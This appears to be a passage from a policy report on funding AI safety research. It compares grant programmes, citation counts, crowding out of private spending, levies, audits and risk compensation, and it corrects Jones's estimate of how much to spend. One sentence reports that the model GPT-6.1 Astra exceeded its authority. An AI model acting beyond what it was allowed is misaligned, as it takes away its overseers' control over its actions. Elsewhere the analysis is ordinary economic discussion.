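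Without such access, outsiders can seldom show that their results hold at the frontier. Data filtering should get relatively cheaper as models grow, but its benefit for larger models is less certain. A more capable model might work out some of the filtered-out biology from related subjects, and a test on models with 6.9 billion parameters would not reveal this. Checking requires repeating the experiment at a larger scale, which only a few companies can afford.

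### The cases compared

Each assessment in the table is from the position of a developer with no special connection to the funder or the researchers. The table includes Anthropic's classifiers for comparison, since the company paid for that research itself.

| Case | Permission | Disclosure | Ability | Fit with frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Uncertain: recipients own the results, and the Project's licence may serve only its members | Likely for papers, but the public guidance has no rule for code | Varies: an optimiser needs a change to the code, while theory needs a specialist | Mostly unknown: the grants are too small for large trials |
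| NSF grants | Likely: anyone can read the papers, but universities may hold patents | Likely for papers, less so for code | Demanding: the developer must show that its product meets a method's assumptions | Weak for language models: only two of 11 projects clearly concern generative AI |
| AI Forge | Likely, if teams use the recommended open-source licences | Uncertain: teams must share with the forum but need not post their code publicly | Unknown: no results by late August 2026 | Promising: DARPA plans access to models and computing on the companies' scale |
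| ARIA | Yes for the shared tools, not always for security products | Yes in cybersecurity: teams must publish specifications and proofs | Demanding: each setting needs its own model and specification | Partial: a proof covers only the setting it describes |
| Resolution | Likely for papers, undecided for tools | Likely: openness is its default, with exceptions for dangerous results | Demanding: much of the work is theory | Unknown: it has ruled out large training runs |
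| Inspect | Yes: MIT License | Yes: the code is public | Moderate: users need engineers and a secure place to run tests | Good: it works with many companies' models, though a test may not suit a release decision |
| Data filtering | Yes: the team published the method for others to use | Yes: the paper also reports what failed | Demanding: the developer must train from scratch and judge borderline documents | Unproven: the models were small and handled only text |
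| Anthropic's classifiers | Probably: rivals can imitate the design | Partial: Anthropic withheld some details for security | Demanding: each developer trains its own classifiers | Good for Anthropic, which tested them on its own traffic |

Inspect comes closest to reaching every developer for free, and it is the only case in which a public body wrote and released a finished product. The grant programmes do reasonably well on permission and disclosure, but they leave developers to do most of the adaptation.

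AI Forge and Anthropic's classifiers are the strongest candidates here because frontier developers are closely involved in both and outsiders may not see everything. A funder can ask for both access and publication, but a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

### What developers publish and whose work they use

The best count of published work comes from Strauss and colleagues, who collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team used a language model to sort them and identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

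In generative AI as a whole, the companies' papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' had 78,858, although the companies published fewer than half as many papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The gap may be even wider, because the count seems to omit OpenAI's main InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI research in the count. Citations measure attention, though, and a developer can cite a method without using it.

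Safety accounted for 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, so there is little sign that companies publish less about safety than about other subjects. But they leave out a good deal about products already in use. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering practices from companies and universities combined. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

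They also found some evidence that both groups published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. The company may be holding research back for competitive reasons, or its staff may have less time for papers now that they also build the Gemini models. The count ends in March 2025, so it excludes the detailed accounts of screening costs and training pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI published later. Those accounts are useful to other developers, but the companies decided what to include.

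It is harder to measure how much safety research developers take from outside. Strauss and colleagues counted citations to each institution's papers but did not examine whose work the companies cited. They found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between companies and universities. They also noted that experts constantly move between the two, and a researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge that citations do not record. Developers may therefore benefit from public funding as much by hiring the people it trains as by using the papers it pays for, which favours companies that can afford to hire those people.

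Developers build on outside work in some cases but not others. Anthropic's Petri runs on Inspect, while OpenAI built its own biosecurity filters. The public record probably understates how much developers use outside ideas, because a company could adopt one in a private training run without telling anyone.

There is even less evidence on whether Chinese developers draw on safety research funded in the West. The five companies in Strauss and colleagues' count are all American-owned, so the count does not cover Chinese developers. A Chinese company can use Inspect and read *Deep Ignorance* like any other company, but it has no access to work that stays inside AI Forge.

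China's leading developers probably have the expertise to use published safety research. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, study why some countries catch up and others fall behind by looking at their absorptive capacity, meaning their ability to understand and use outside knowledge. Companies that already train large models have the staff to understand a paper on filtering or testing. Data filtering would also suit a developer such as DeepSeek, which releases its models for anyone to download.

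DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors might still decide against filtering, as a Western developer might. If a company reported which subjects it filtered and whether it used a published word list or classifier, outsiders would have some evidence of where the method came from.

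## Whether public money adds to developers' own safety spending or replaces it

Several of the funders described so far have tried to avoid paying for work that companies would have done anyway, as ARIA did when it cancelled its £18 million competition. Suppose a government spends *G* on research and companies respond by cutting their own spending by a share *c* of that amount. Total spending then rises by only (1 − *c*)*G*. If *c* were one third for the Alignment Project's £27 million, total spending would rise by £18 million, and if *c* were 1, it would not rise at all. *c* can also be negative, when public research encourages companies to do more of their own.

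### Evidence from other fields

Economists were trying to measure how much public research money replaces private spending long before the AI industry existed. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed the statistical studies then available and called the findings "ambivalent". They also said the studies did not specify the intended experiment clearly enough. This is a serious fault because governments and companies both tend to invest in fields with good research opportunities, so public and private spending can rise together even if neither causes the other.

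Later research has tended to find that subsidies increase private spending, and some of it uses better designs. In *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (2014), Bronzini and Iachini studied a programme in northern Italy that gave subsidies to companies whose proposals scored above a cut-off. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the subsidy. Investment did not rise significantly across the whole sample. Small companies increased theirs by roughly the amount of the subsidy, but larger ones did not.

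*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the rankings of applicants for US Department of Energy grants to small businesses, and found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. The effect was stronger for companies short of finance. Both studies suggest that a grant does the most for a company that could not otherwise pay for the research, such as Developer B in the invented example. A few very rich developers look more like the larger Italian companies, and a grant of £1 million would hardly affect their plans.

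There is some evidence of a gain among larger companies too. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, isolated the effect of public money by using changes in defence budgets, which governments mostly make for military reasons. They estimated that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. But defence ministries also buy the resulting products, which gives companies a reason to spend more of their own money. AI Forge might have a similar effect, but the Alignment Project does not buy products.

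All three of these studies concern money paid to companies, but most AI safety grants go to universities and non-profits. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by Azoulay and colleagues, is a closer comparison because it examines American medical research grants. It uses quirks in the funding rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to two to three additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Outside research can therefore prompt more private work, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict. The effect is likely to be weaker in AI, because a drug company can patent and sell what it builds on public science, while a developer that builds on a public safety method usually earns nothing extra.

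A new grant can also increase the budget without adding research if it pays a researcher who would otherwise have done safety work at a company. Resolution's hiring from AISI shows how easily this can happen in a field with few experienced staff. Training new researchers would reduce the problem, but slowly.

### Who should pay

A separate objection to public funding is that those who create a risk should pay to reduce it, as polluters pay for cleaning up. Even if every grant led to additional research, taxpayers would be covering a cost created by developers' businesses.

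Companies pay for some outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. The fund supports independent researchers, mainly in developing ways to test models for dangerous abilities. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA backed a $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. OpenAI has also donated to the Alignment Project.

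These pools partly answer the fairness objection, and they show that companies see some value in research they do not control. But the sums are small for such rich companies, contributions are voluntary, and developers that pay nothing can still read the papers. Outsiders also cannot check whether the money comes out of a company's existing safety budget.

The reply to the fairness objection is that research meant for everyone needs a funder with no commercial interest in the results. A company has little reason to pay for work showing that its main method is unsafe, or for a cheaper version of a safeguard that it has and its competitors lack. It may also prefer to fund research that will favour its own products. A public body can fund the work that a company would pass over for these reasons.

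Developers could pay for safety research that an independent body chooses and publishes, at no cost to taxpayers. The Stanford economist Jones raises the idea of taxing the processors used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. In the invented example, a levy of 0.5% on computing bills would raise $50 million from Developer A and $0.5 million from Developer B, enough to cover the $50 million discovery. A would pay about what it would have spent alone, and B's total cost for the year would fall from $55 million to $5.5 million.

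### Subsidies, audits and fines

A levy is one of several ways a government can make companies spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares subsidies with the others in a mathematical model where one company provides a language model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider bears none of the loss directly.

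The provider and the agencies can both invest in safety by adding training data. The provider first improves the model for every agency. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, and each agency decides how much further training to buy for its own version. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. The provider cares about safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

Each agency keeps adding data until the next unit costs as much as the accidents it would prevent. The total it wants is

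*K* = (*βbA* ÷ *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)),

where *λ* is the price of a unit of data, *b* is the cost of accidents caused by too little training, *A* measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, and *β* measures how quickly extra data reduces accidents. If the provider has already supplied part of *K*, the agency buys only the rest. So as long as the agencies are still buying, more investment by the provider replaces theirs one for one, and the total does not change. This is complete crowding out.

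The table applies Tsoy's formulas to invented figures, with *β* = 1 and *bA* ÷ *λ* = 10,000, so *K* is 100. It also assumes that four times as much of the provider's data is worth only twice as much to the agencies.

| Policy | Provider's contribution | Each agency's own | Total safety investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Public money pays 43% of the provider's safety costs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
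| Public money pays 77% of the provider's safety costs | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Public money pays half of the agencies' safety costs | 20 | 121 | 141 |
| Fines double the cost of accidents | 40 | 101 | 141 |
| Audits require a total of 141 | 40 | 101 | 141 |

A subsidy to the provider has no effect on total safety until it covers more than 60% of the provider's costs. Below that level, it only saves the agencies money. Every agency can use a published discovery, just as it can use the provider's contribution, so a discovery could also replace private work without improving total safety. Subsidising the agencies works better here, even though the provider then does less.

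Fines, audits and subsidies lead to the same level of safety but differ in who pays. Fines and audits need little public money, but they reduce profits, which could slow the use of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at the taxpayer's expense. Tsoy notes that a regulator could recover part of that expense by taxing the companies, which is close to Jones's suggestion.

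There is still a good case for subsidising the provider, since its work benefits every agency but its fees capture only part of the gain. In the example, if the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a fixed subscription, the provider contributes 40, while the industry as a whole would want it to contribute 80. The agencies would be willing to pay for the difference together, but each bargains separately. A subsidy can close this gap. Competition between the agencies, by contrast, leads each to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

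These results apply to ordinary mistakes such as bad advice or offensive language. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Fines would work less well against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and may not expect to be around to pay at all. Audits before release avoid this problem, but they need good tests, which publicly funded research can supply.

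### When cheaper safety leads to riskier products

Even research that adds to private spending can fail to reduce risk, because a developer may respond to better safeguards by building something more dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds this effect in a model of two states racing to use a new technology. If the states are not yet using the riskiest versions, making those versions safer does less good than expected and can even increase the total danger.

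A simplified example with one developer and invented numbers shows the mechanism. The developer can release a cautious product or a bold one. Success would be worth $10 billion to it, and a disaster would cost it $10 billion. The cautious product has a 40% chance of success and a 2% chance of disaster, so its expected value is $3.8 billion. The bold product has a 60% chance of success, and its chance of disaster depends on how good the safety research is.

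| Chance that the bold product causes a disaster | Its expected value | What the developer releases | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, before the research | $3.0 billion | Cautious product | 2% |
| 15%, after a partial improvement | $4.5 billion | Bold product | 15% |
| 1%, after a thorough improvement | $5.9 billion | Bold product | 1% |

The partial improvement halves the danger of the bold product but makes a disaster more than seven times as likely, because the developer now chooses to release that product. The developer switches once the bold product's risk falls below 22%. It acts in its own interest, and most of the people a disaster would hurt have no part in the decision. A thorough improvement makes everyone safer, and so does a partial one if the developer was going to release the bold product anyway, as it might if it feared losing to a rival.

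A frontier developer may face a similar choice when stronger safeguards let it release a model it would otherwise have held back. OpenAI strengthened its controls in the summer of 2026 and then released Astra, which it had delayed because of the model's cyber abilities. Safeguards can therefore affect which models a company releases as well as how safe each one is, though this example does not show that the release raised the overall risk. A rule that sets an acceptable level of risk would limit the problem.

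*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a different subsidy, one that makes computing cheaper for developers, who can use it for safety or performance. In its model, the developer with the better system is more likely to win the race, but a disaster hurts all of them. Whether the subsidy improves safety depends on how much harder safety becomes as systems improve.

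Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. Cheaper computing lets it use four times as much for both safety and performance. Each improves with the square root of the computing used for it, so both double. The extra safety work alone would double the odds to 18 to 1. If doubling performance divides those odds by four, they end up at 4.5 to 1, or a chance of about 82%, which is worse than before. If it divides them by only 1.4, they end up at about 12.9 to 1, or 93%, which is better. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. By the same reasoning, a tax on processors would make developers safer in the first case and less safe in the second, not counting the effect of any research the tax funded.

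A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because the others can no longer compete and the winner can afford to be careful. Smaller subsidies have less predictable effects. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can lead the rival to neglect safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to compensate. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by proving them. Nobody has measured how steeply the difficulty of safety rises at the frontier.

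Their model is a reason to separate support for safety from support for AI in general. A tax credit or cheap computing for a developer would lower its computing bill, and it could spend the savings on performance, whereas a grant to an outside researcher does not lower that bill.

### Safety research that also improves capability

Some safety research makes models more capable, whatever the developer intends. In 2017, researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train simulated robots and software agents that play video games. Developers later applied it to language models, which made the models better at following instructions and helped make them commercially successful. Publishing such a method lets every developer improve its products, which could speed up the race between them.

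In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues tested how far safety and capability overlap. They combined each model's scores on ordinary tests into a single measure of capability and compared it with the model's scores on safety tests. Several safety scores rose closely with capability. The correlation was about 80% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could therefore report progress on "safety" by training a larger model. Other safety measures got worse as capability rose. For example, more capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

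These correlations do not show that safety research raised capability. Larger models may simply do better on almost any exam. The study is also more than two years old, and the pattern in newer models is less simple. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was better at hard tasks but also exceeded its authority. Data filtering shows that a method can improve safety without improving the product.

Where safety improves along with capability, companies already have a commercial reason to pay for it, so a grant probably replaces their money. Where safety is unrelated to capability or gets worse as capability improves, private spending is likely to be too low, and published results are less likely to speed up the AI race. The NSF directed its money toward this second kind of work by refusing to fund efforts to improve safety through better accuracy. A funder could apply the same idea to finished projects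 by checking whether they raised a safety score more than a bigger model would have.

### How much to spend

None of this settles how much money AI safety research deserves in total. Jones (2025) offers the most explicit calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He asks what share of income people should give up to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone, counting only the value of their own lives.

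| Input | Jones's baseline |
|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | Half |
| Effect of spending one year's entire GDP | Removes half of the removable risk |
| Value of one American life | $10 million, about 180 years of consumption |
| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years |
| Value placed on future generations | None |

With these inputs, he finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is halved. In 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, the best level averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it. For comparison, he notes that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

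The baseline result is inconsistent with its own inputs. With GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to mix units, treating ten years' income as one unit but measuring the value of life in single years of consumption. If all ten years of spending are counted, the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

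Spending large sums can still be right under different assumptions. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a 5% risk and the corrected units, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. If the risk stays at 1% but a future generation is given some weight, as in one of Jones's variations, the best amount is between 2% and 3%. The conclusion therefore depends much more on the size of the risk, and on whether future people count, than it appears to from the published figures.

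Actual funding is far below any of these amounts. According to Gilson (2026), Jones puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The list of programmes below is partial, and amounts in pounds are converted at $1.34, the rate implied by OpenAI's gift. Most of the programmes spread their funding over several years.

| Public, philanthropic or pooled funding | $ million |
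|---|---|
| Resolution, including the conditional part | 160 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 79 |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | 40 |
| Alignment Project | 36 |
| NSF's first awards | 11 |
| AI Safety Fund | 10 |
| Multi-agent safety call | 10 |
| Total | 346 |

One per cent of GDP for a single year is about 900 times this total. AISI's budget would add roughly $88 million a year. The largest omission is developers' own safety spending, which they do not report in a comparable form. Jones's figure covers every way of reducing the risk, including lost output, so the cost of a training pause would count towards it. The gap therefore does not measure how much more governments should spend on research grants.

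The research field could not absorb such sums quickly either. At the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000, $310 billion would pay for about half a million grants, but the project received some 800 applications.

If each of the 340 million or so people in the US is valued at $10 million, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total. The present $346 million is therefore worth spending if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten million, which is one part in 100,000 of a 1% risk. If companies cut their own research by half as much as the public spends, the publicly funded research would need to lower the probability by about twice as much.

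Jones's baseline estimate is that $346 million would lower the risk by only about 0.4 in ten million, but that estimate assumes a dollar spent today does little more than one spent after trillions have already been spent. Early money in a neglected field probably does more, because researchers can start with the most promising questions. Jones also assumes that the research lowers the risk. If a developer releases the bold product because of a partial safeguard, spending more on the same research would not help until the safeguard became good enough.
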